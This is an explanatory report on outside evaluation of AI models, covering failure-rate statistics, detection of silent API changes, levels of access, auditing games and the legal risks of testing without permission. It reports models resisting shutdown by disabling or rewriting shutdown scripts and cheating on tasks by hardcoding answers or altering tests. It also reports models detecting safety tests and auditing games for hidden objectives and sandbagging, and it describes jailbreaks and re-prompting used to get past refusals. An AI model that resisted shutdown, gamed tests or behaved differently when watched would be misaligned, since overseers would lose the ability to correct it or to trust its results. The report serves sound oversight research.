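In June 2025 METR published tests of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model, and estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. The best of the six, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes (confidence interval 13 to 64 minutes). METR judged the mid-2025 DeepSeek models to be about as capable as frontier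 models from late 2024.

METR spent about one working day drawing out each model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so better scaffolds might have raised the scores. It had trouble giving one Qwen model a larger token budget because the API was unreliable. METR also read transcripts, which it could do without DeepSeek's help, and found 15 attempts by R1-0528 to cheat, mostly by writing the expected answers into the program or altering the tests.

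In November 2025, METR published a time horizon for K2 Thinking only 13 days after the model's release. But METR is a small nonprofit that chooses which models to test and does not promise to cover them all, so it will miss some.

Evaluators in China also test without an invitation. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The group used DeepSeek's public API and received no funding, free computing or special access from the company, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It did so in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one on blackmail.

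Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek didn't release this version until the 17th. Fangcun may have spent the first two weeks testing earlier versions for comparison. Anyone repeating the work needs to know which version gave each answer, and with a hosted model the evaluator's own log may be the only record.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to produce the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings. Even with DeepSeek's agreement, Concordia had only black-box access. It sent prompts and read the answers, as Fangcun did without an agreement.

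### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* prompts independently from some population, sends each to the model once, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

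To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, the evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 2,000 tokens per trial, this takes 60 million tokens, which cost $600 at $10 per million. At the prices CAISI listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, they would cost at most $209. A small nonprofit can afford either amount. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 6,300, and the evaluator would then need about 47,000 trials in total to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

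Long tasks are too expensive to run thousands of times. At AISI's figure of $85 for a run through its simulated network, 30,000 runs would cost $2.55 million. Evaluators therefore run such tests only a few times and accept wide margins of error. K3's score of zero out of 41 on the V8 flaws is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if those flaws are a fair sample of similar ones. Its one success in ten runs on the network is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

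Even 30,000 trials without a failure provide little evidence about kinds of prompts the evaluator did not sample. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always makes the model fail. An evaluator that draws 30,000 different prompts will almost certainly find some of these. Repeating a prompt gives more information only about that prompt, so an evaluator that draws 100 prompts and sends each 300 times has a 90% chance of finding none, even though it also runs 30,000 trials.

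Attackers search for prompts that cause failures rather than picking prompts at random, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts does not protect against them. When Concordia attacked V4 Pro 0813 with jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) and adapted them as it went, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The bound also assumes that the evaluator recognises every failure. If its scoring catches only half of them, the true bound is twice as high.

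A failure rate below 1 in 10,000 can still mean many failures. Fangcun reported that V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its release. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, that would be 16.8 billion exchanges, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 1.7 million failures that week on OpenRouter alone.

The bound applies only to the model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and filters that the evaluator tested. If the developer changes any of these, the old trials don't establish a bound for the changed product.

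### Detecting a silent change

Downloaded weights stay the same, so two evaluators whose files have matching checksums know that they ran the same model, even if they ran it a year apart. The developer may publish a better version, but it cannot replace the copies that other people have already downloaded.

Hosted models change often, and customers may not hear about it. Developers alter them to fix safety problems, cut costs or adapt to new hardware. In three incidents in 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X got a version with an altered system prompt, because of rogue employees or a bad update. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that year degraded some of Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite both examples as reasons for outsiders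 to monitor hosted models.

An evaluator can monitor a released model for changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and testing whether the answers still come from the same distribution. Comparing single answers is not enough, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes one way to run the test. The evaluator collects a batch of answers on each date and measures how different the batches are. It then shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random and measures the difference again, many times. If the random splits rarely differ as much as the real batches did, the model has probably changed.

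This takes a lot of text. A cheaper method uses log probabilities, numbers that some APIs return to show how much probability the model gave each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and average the log probabilities over several requests. They repeat this later and compare the averages, again by shuffling.

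To see how small a change they could detect, they made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by retraining them slightly, deleting some weights or adding noise. They scored each method on how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, against 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for repeating a set of algebra questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking one model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents with their method, and $146 and $332 with the other two.

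The team then checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. It found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The weights of those models are public and fixed, so the hosts must have changed how they served the models or swapped the files. An evaluator that uses a third-party host therefore can't rely on the model staying the same, as it could with a downloaded copy.

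Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and Lalanne's group could reach on OpenRouter return log probabilities. B3IT, the method in the group's 2026 paper, needs only the model's answers. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If two tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and the temperature is *T*, the ratio of their probabilities is *e*<sup>(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*</sup>. When the scores are tied, each token comes up half the time at any temperature. If an update moves the scores 0.01 apart, the ratio at a temperature of 1 becomes 1.01, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes about 22,000, so one of the tokens almost never appears.

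B3IT uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability. To find them, the evaluator sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. The evaluator later sends the same inputs again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The researchers tested B3IT on 131 endpoints and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's answers. After the model changes, the evaluator may have to find new inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for every model.

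These methods can miss changes to a model, especially if the provider tries to hide them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated model equality testing on smaller models that the provider had secretly replaced with quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save money. The test detected the switch less than 20% of the time, and usually not much more often than the 5% expected by chance. These methods can also wrongly flag honest providers, because the same model can give different answers when run on different software.

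An alarm is a reason to run the full tests again, because it does not show what has changed or whether the change matters for safety.

### Limits of uninvited testing

An uninvited evaluator can start no earlier than the public, on the day of release. The assessment of K3 took the British and American institutes a week, and METR normally needs longer. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can still withdraw it or add filters. Once people have downloaded the weights, as AISI points out, nobody can recall them. It is then too late for the evaluator to stop the release, but they can still warn defenders and perhaps influence the next one.

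Safeguards make a hosted model's abilities harder to measure. When the model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked it. AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, but that would be less likely to work against stronger filters. In the K3 assessment, the American closed models ran with their system-level safeguards off, which only their developers could arrange. An evaluator without an agreement has to test those models with the safeguards on, and may underestimate what someone who bypassed them could do.

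In Concordia's work for DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 12% figure applies to customers of a guarded API and the 40% figure to people who run the weights themselves, so reporting only one of them could mislead readers.

Evaluators may also be able to download fewer models in future. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals to put a model online and to release its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will compare each model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will release its weights only if the company's analysis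 shows a documented margin below its danger thresholds. The company does not promise to publish that analysis in full.

This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it would take away outsiders' best means of checking DeepSeek's most capable models. Outsiders would have to use the API, with its filters, and rely on the company's claims about what the models can do without those filters.

Developers can also restrict who buys access. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024, and in 2025 it started asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models. An evaluator in a blocked country may have to buy access through a reseller, which might supply a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for such resellers.

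Identity checks could also let a developer recognize an evaluator's account and serve it a more cautious model than other customers get. There is no evidence that a developer did this in any of the cases above. An evaluator could check for it by having someone unconnected buy access and comparing the two accounts' answers, using the same statistics that detect changes over time. The evaluator could not make this comparison if identity checks barred the second account.

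Models can also recognise tests without any help from the developer. In June 2026 the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). According to Chow (2026), *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier and were now close to American ones. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

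Fangcun and Concordia also saw models recognise tests, and both warned readers to interpret their results with care. Concordia saw this often in its shutdown tests, so even the 40% figure may not reflect what the model would do in real use. Running more trials does not help, because evaluators who send 30,000 prompts that the model recognises as tests learn only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic and read the model's reasoning where the API shows it, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to detect manipulated answers and found that extra queries are a poor substitute for deeper access in some audits.

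## What deeper access reveals that outside testing misses

A developer that agrees to an assessment can give an evaluator deeper access to the model, unpublished information about it, and time to work before release, all of which an outsider lacks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades each of these and combines the grades into three access levels. It ties the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

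### Three levels of access

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as log probabilities, and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access also lets the evaluator read and alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and retrain it towards any goal.

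| Level | Model access | Information | Working days | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and with filters off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also how the company ran its own tests, and its tool and sampling settings | At least 20 | How the model performs when testers work hard to draw out its abilities or break its safeguards |
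| AL3 | White-box | Also the make-up of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 | The best available estimate of the model's maximum abilities, and whether the company's own results hold up |

Unlike ordinary customers, evaluators with AL1's black-box access can test a model before release and switch off its filters. Someone who tests a non-member's closed model through its API therefore falls below AL1. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave such an evaluator with too few results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits because it has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

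Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has roughly the model access of AL3 and unlimited time to test it after release, but none of the unpublished information that even AL1 includes.

The benefits of AL3 for closed models are partly a prediction. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their evidence came from open models.

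### How much access three kinds of audit need

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much extra access helps an auditor. They set up audits whose answers they already knew, then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could learn from, and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

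| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 labelled replies per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

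In the first two tasks, the lowest level of access was the classifier's yes-or-no answer. The next levels were the raw score behind that answer and then the classifier's three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. For the language models, the levels were the text of the reply, a summary of its log probabilities, and then six hidden layers.

A fairness gap is the difference between how often a classifier *f* says yes to members of two groups:

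gap = | E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0] |

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them can calculate it without knowing how the classifier works.

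Outsiders can find other faults this way too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor that saw only the predictions of 32 clinical models found deliberately planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that a check against the model did not confirm, so somebody has to verify what such an auditor reports.

Access was decisive for detecting manipulated answers. In this task, a dishonest developer runs the classifier on a different input from the one the auditor asked about and presents the result as the answer. The researchers made the fraud hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that got the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored each probe by its chance of ranking a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

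Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, for an average of about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on very few queries. The first layer probably helped because it keeps the most information about the input, so a probe can detect that the input doesn't match the question. Increasing the number of queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

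When an evaluator runs downloaded weights, the developer can't swap the input. With a closed API, the developer controls the answers and decides whether to return anything else.

### Lie detection on familiar and unfamiliar lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used recorded replies from four open-weight language models. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and a system prompt told it to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and reply but not the system prompt. The scores below are averages for the largest probe.

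| Model | 3,000 replies, text only | 3,000 replies, with log probabilities | 100 replies, with one hidden layer as well | 3,000 replies, with one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Access to one hidden layer made a large difference for Qwen, where 100 replies with the layer beat 3,000 without it. The two did equally well for Gemma, and the 3,000 replies without the layer did better for Mistral. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although Mistral's deeper layers helped more. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

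The researchers then tried the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With every layer and all 3,000 replies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The probes did worst when a model deliberately picked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking. They scored 0.74 on Qwen, but only 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. On those two models, probes given only the text and log probabilities did somewhat better than those with full access.

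In another test, models falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. The Qwen probe scored 0.87, but only 0.62 when the researchers limited the test to replies that denied knowledge, so much of its success may have come from distinguishing "yes" from "no". The probes transferred best to lies that models told about their own character, scoring 0.81 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma. System prompts could tell the model to lie both in that test and in training, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effects of such an instruction.

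With more training examples, the probes with hidden-layer access also became slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, probably because they fitted the training lies too closely. An evaluator with full access to a model and a lie detector that scores 0.99 in tests could therefore still have little reason to call the model honest.

### Trading access for queries, and the limits of small models

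Goyal and colleagues tested whether one resource can replace another by drawing level curves, which join combinations that produce equally good audits. If a curve links high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can use more of one to make up for less of the other. On Mistral, for example, more replies made up for the missing hidden layers. For manipulated answers, more queries could not replace access at the lowest level, because no number of yes-or-no answers raised the score above chance.

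Charnock and colleagues write that one aspect of access does not appear to substitute for another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find through black-box testing, even with the full training data. They accept that log probabilities can partly make up for a short assessment by giving more precise estimates from fewer samples. Whether one kind of access can replace another depends on what the auditor is looking for, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. A developer can reasonably offer more queries in place of deeper access for a fairness audit, but not for a search for backdoors.

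We can infer little about frontier models from the exact figures, because each classifier had five inputs and, from the layer sizes given, 865 parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The reasoning behind the fairness result should hold at any size, since outside testers can always measure averages of a model's answers. The manipulation result is less certain to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's reply contains far more information than a yes or no, and an evaluator would usually notice a reply to a different question. A developer could more realistically cheat by giving evaluators a more cautious model than other customers get, but the researchers did not test this.

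The lie-detection task used real language models, but the lies were artificial and the probes were simple. A probe's score is only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same access, because a better method might extract more. Even the highest level of access covered only the hidden layers. It didn't include retraining the model or reading its training records, so the small gains from deeper layers don't show that an auditor could do without either.

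### The search for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran one in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the three teams' success to access to the model's weights and training data, and note that the fourth team, which had only API access, failed.

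This result is often cited as evidence for deeper access, but one failed team is a very small sample. The game also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. This matters for non-members because an evaluator of an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the data, and the game did not test that combination.

Researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents in July 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

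With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool used a second AI model to write varied fragments of text, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it slightly. One of them, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models then admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

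Sheshadri and colleagues class the winning tool as black-box because it only sends and reads text. But the evaluator has to bypass the chat format, which is easy with downloaded weights and may be impossible through a commercial API, so evaluators with more than a customer's access still have an advantage. The investigator model, Haiku 4.5, is also small by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of internal evidence.

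Other studies give a similarly mixed picture:

- *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that white-box tools helped auditors discover what a model was hiding. When auditors asked about the secret directly, though, it worked better to write the first words of the model's answer for it.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that auditors looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five correctly with access to internals, and two of five once they could also train the models.
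- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and wrongly accused neither of two harmless ones. These saboteurs had no training in concealment.

All these researchers planted the behaviours they were looking for. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers train a behaviour into a model strongly affects how well four interpretability techniques reveal it. The techniques performed poorly overall and depended on extras such as a reference model for comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether tools that succeed in these games also find behaviours that arise by accident. Deeper access gives an evaluator more ways to find a hidden objective, but no current method can show that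 a model doesn't have one.

### AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues grade access to a model, while Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit can give in a whole company. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model with filters on or off, some internal documents, written statements, interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems, concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
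| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
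| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at AAL-1 accept most of what the company tells them, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate cheating by a well-resourced company, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but were unsure.

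A voluntary evaluator cannot reach any of these levels without the developer's agreement. Even AAL-1 requires internal documents, written statements from the company and conversations with its staff. Evaluators of an open-weight model can study its internals as closely as an AAL-3 auditor would, but only for that one model, and they learn nothing about the organisation.

An outside finding can still be stronger than an AAL-1 finding. An evaluator that downloads a model and gets it to write a working attack program has shown that the model can do so, without relying on the developer's word. An AAL-1 auditor who reports that the company has no riskier model in development is mostly repeating what the company said. The levels describe confidence in conclusions about the company, and an outsider can know more than a low-level auditor about one released product.

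### What outside tests cannot see

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when auditors examine one part of a company and draw a mistaken conclusion about the whole. Evaluators who see only released products are especially prone to this error.

Developers keep many models that the public never uses, including research models, trial versions for partners and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the public product. Outsiders may not know they exist. A reassuring test result for the flagship chatbot doesn't show how a more capable model that the company's engineers are already using behaves.

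Outsiders also can't see training records. They can sometimes recover fragments of the training data, and Goyal and colleagues cite research that did so through an API. Recovering a passage can prove that a text was in the data, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that the text was absent. Outsiders can't tell how many large training runs a company has done, or whether it abandoned a safety test after a bad result.

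A company may protect its public API well but its stored model weights badly. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that outside evaluators had tested, so good results from testing the API might not apply to the stolen copy.

Incident logs record failures that the developer noticed, including near misses. Public reports can disprove a developer's claim that it has had no serious incidents, but a lack of reports can't confirm the claim.

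The same imbalance affects most claims about a non-member. An outsider can often show that a problem exists, but usually needs the developer's records to rule one out.

| Claim about a non-member | Access needed to support it | Available without agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Its released model can do a certain dangerous task | Prompts and answers | Yes, though safeguards on a closed model may hide the ability |
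| Its released model treats two groups differently | Enough prompts and answers | Yes |
| Its released model rarely fails on a certain kind of prompt | Thousands of prompts and answers | Yes, if the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Its released model could not do the task even without safeguards | A version without safeguards, and the ability to retrain it | Only for open-weight models, and with limited confidence |
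| It gives evaluators the same model as other customers | The weights, or records of what the company serves | Not for closed models, though comparing accounts may expose a difference |
| Its model has no hidden objective | Weights, training data and better methods than now exist | No, though evaluators can search open weights for one |
| It did not train on certain data | Training records | No |
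| It has published all its important safety results | Internal test reports and transcripts | No |
| It is not using a more dangerous model internally | A full list of models and records of computing use | No |
| Its model weights are safe from theft | Security records, staff interviews and inspections | No |
| It has had no serious incidents | Incident logs and staff interviews | No, though a public report can disprove it |

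## Legal limits on testing without permission

An evaluator that tests a hosted model without the developer's permission has usually still made a contract with the developer, because opening an account means accepting the terms of use. If the evaluator breaks those terms, it will most likely lose the account. Laws on computer misuse, copyright, trade secrets and defamation also apply. Lawsuits under these laws are less likely, but even a weak one could ruin a small nonprofit.

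### What developers' terms forbid

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), ChatGPT users agree not to bypass safety mitigations, reverse engineer the models, extract output automatically or use output to develop competing models. OpenAI's separate API contract contains similar bans but lets customers extract data by the means the service provides. An evaluator can therefore send 30,000 prompts through the API by script, but would have to type them by hand to test the ChatGPT app, which has its own system prompt and filters. Anthropic's consumer terms also restrict automated access unless the user has an API key or permission.

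Neither company bans testing as such. An evaluator may measure how often a model invents facts or compare how it treats two groups of people and publish the results. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research publications about the API and asks researchers to report safety problems to the company. Conflicts arise when an evaluator tests dangerous abilities or tries to break safeguards.

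Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, users need prior authorization to jailbreak a model. They may not use Claude to design biological weapons, even if they only want to know whether it would help. The rules on hacking do allow security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, so an evaluator that builds its own practice network, as AISI did, may ask Claude to attack it. If Claude's filters still block the attempt, the evaluator can apply to a verification programme for adjusted safeguards, but Anthropic decides who is eligible.

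Rules on copying can affect evaluators, since many of them train small models to score answers or detect lies. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, forbid customers to train competing models. But Anthropic's Usage Policy, which also applies to API customers, requires authorization to train any AI model on Claude's output. An evaluator would therefore need permission to train a scorer on Claude's answers, even though the scorer wouldn't compete with Anthropic's models. OpenAI's ban covers only competing models, and in *We're updating our Usage Policies* the company describes its concern as models intended to replace its own.

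Other developers' terms vary:

- Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI bans circumventing safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.
- xAI's January 2025 policy told users not to get around safeguards unless they had xAI's approval or belonged to an official red team, a group with permission to attack a system.
- DeepSeek's January 2025 terms let customers train other models on its output, even by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

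These rules still apply when an evaluator buys access through another company. Anthropic applies its policy to people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers. Since 20 November 2026, services that give their users direct access to OpenAI's models have needed OpenAI's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An evaluator that uses OpenAI's models through a router could therefore lose access if OpenAI rejects the router.

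### Licences for open-weight models

Evaluators that download a model don't need an account, but they must follow its licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and modify the files for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. An evaluator may therefore remove R1's safeguards, retrain it and publish the results without breaching the licence.

Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) highlights a clause in the Llama 2 licence that can end a user's rights because of intellectual property litigation involving the model's output. This is a bigger problem for an author who suspects that Llama copied her books than for a safety evaluator. Llama 4's April 2025 rules matter more to evaluators because they forbid users to circumvent or remove safety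 measures. Retraining a model to remove its refusals, as safety evaluators do, probably breaks that rule. Meta also withheld the Llama 4 licence from companies based in the European Union, so an evaluator in Berlin has no permission to run the model itself.

Meta could end an evaluator's licence. If the evaluator kept using its copy, Meta could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for copyright infringement, although it is unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

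### What a breach of contract can cost

Anthropic may limit, suspend or close an account as soon as it suspects a violation. Banned users are not allowed to return with a new account or use someone else's, so an evaluator that loses its account can no longer repeat its tests or monitor the model for changes. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties.

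OpenAI lets users appeal, but a successful appeal would not make up for a ruined study. Its consumer terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Organisations also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues it over their use of the service. If a test exposed somebody's medical records and that person sued OpenAI, the evaluator might have to pay those costs.

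A ban from one of Google's AI products could extend to the user's whole Google account. In late November 2026, the suspension of a developer's Google account caused an outcry among users of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that Google then changed Antigravity's terms so that users who break them lose access only to the tool, not to their whole account. The promise covers only Antigravity, so an evaluator testing another Google model would be wise to use a Google account that it doesn't also use for email.

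A developer could also sue for damages, but it would struggle to recover money for bad publicity. In the closest case, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the nonprofit published reports about hate speech on the social network. X argued that the researchers had broken its terms by scraping posts, and it sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertisers it had lost. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024. He found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech while avoiding a defamation claim, in which the truth of the reports would have been at issue. X appealed. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a developer would have difficulty using a contract claim to punish an evaluator for an accurate report.

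### Why breaking the terms is usually not a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A basic first offence carries up to a year in prison, and one committed for financial gain carries up to five. A company can also sue if it lost at least $5,000 in a year.

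In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court settled a long-unclear question by ruling that someone who is allowed to use a computer does not "exceed" that access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to get into that part of the database whatever his reason. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared the test to a gate that is either up or down for a given user. A paying API customer has access, so sending prompts that the terms forbid is generally a breach of contract and not a crime.

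*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to an evaluator's position. Academics wanted to set up fake accounts on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington whether they risked prosecution. Judge John Bates held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that otherwise every website owner could define crimes through its terms. Other judges need not follow a trial court's decision, but *Van Buren* supports the same reading.

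*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that a researcher can be liable for breach of contract even when the CFAA claim against them fails. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states held that this probably did not violate the CFAA, because anyone could view the pages without a password. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

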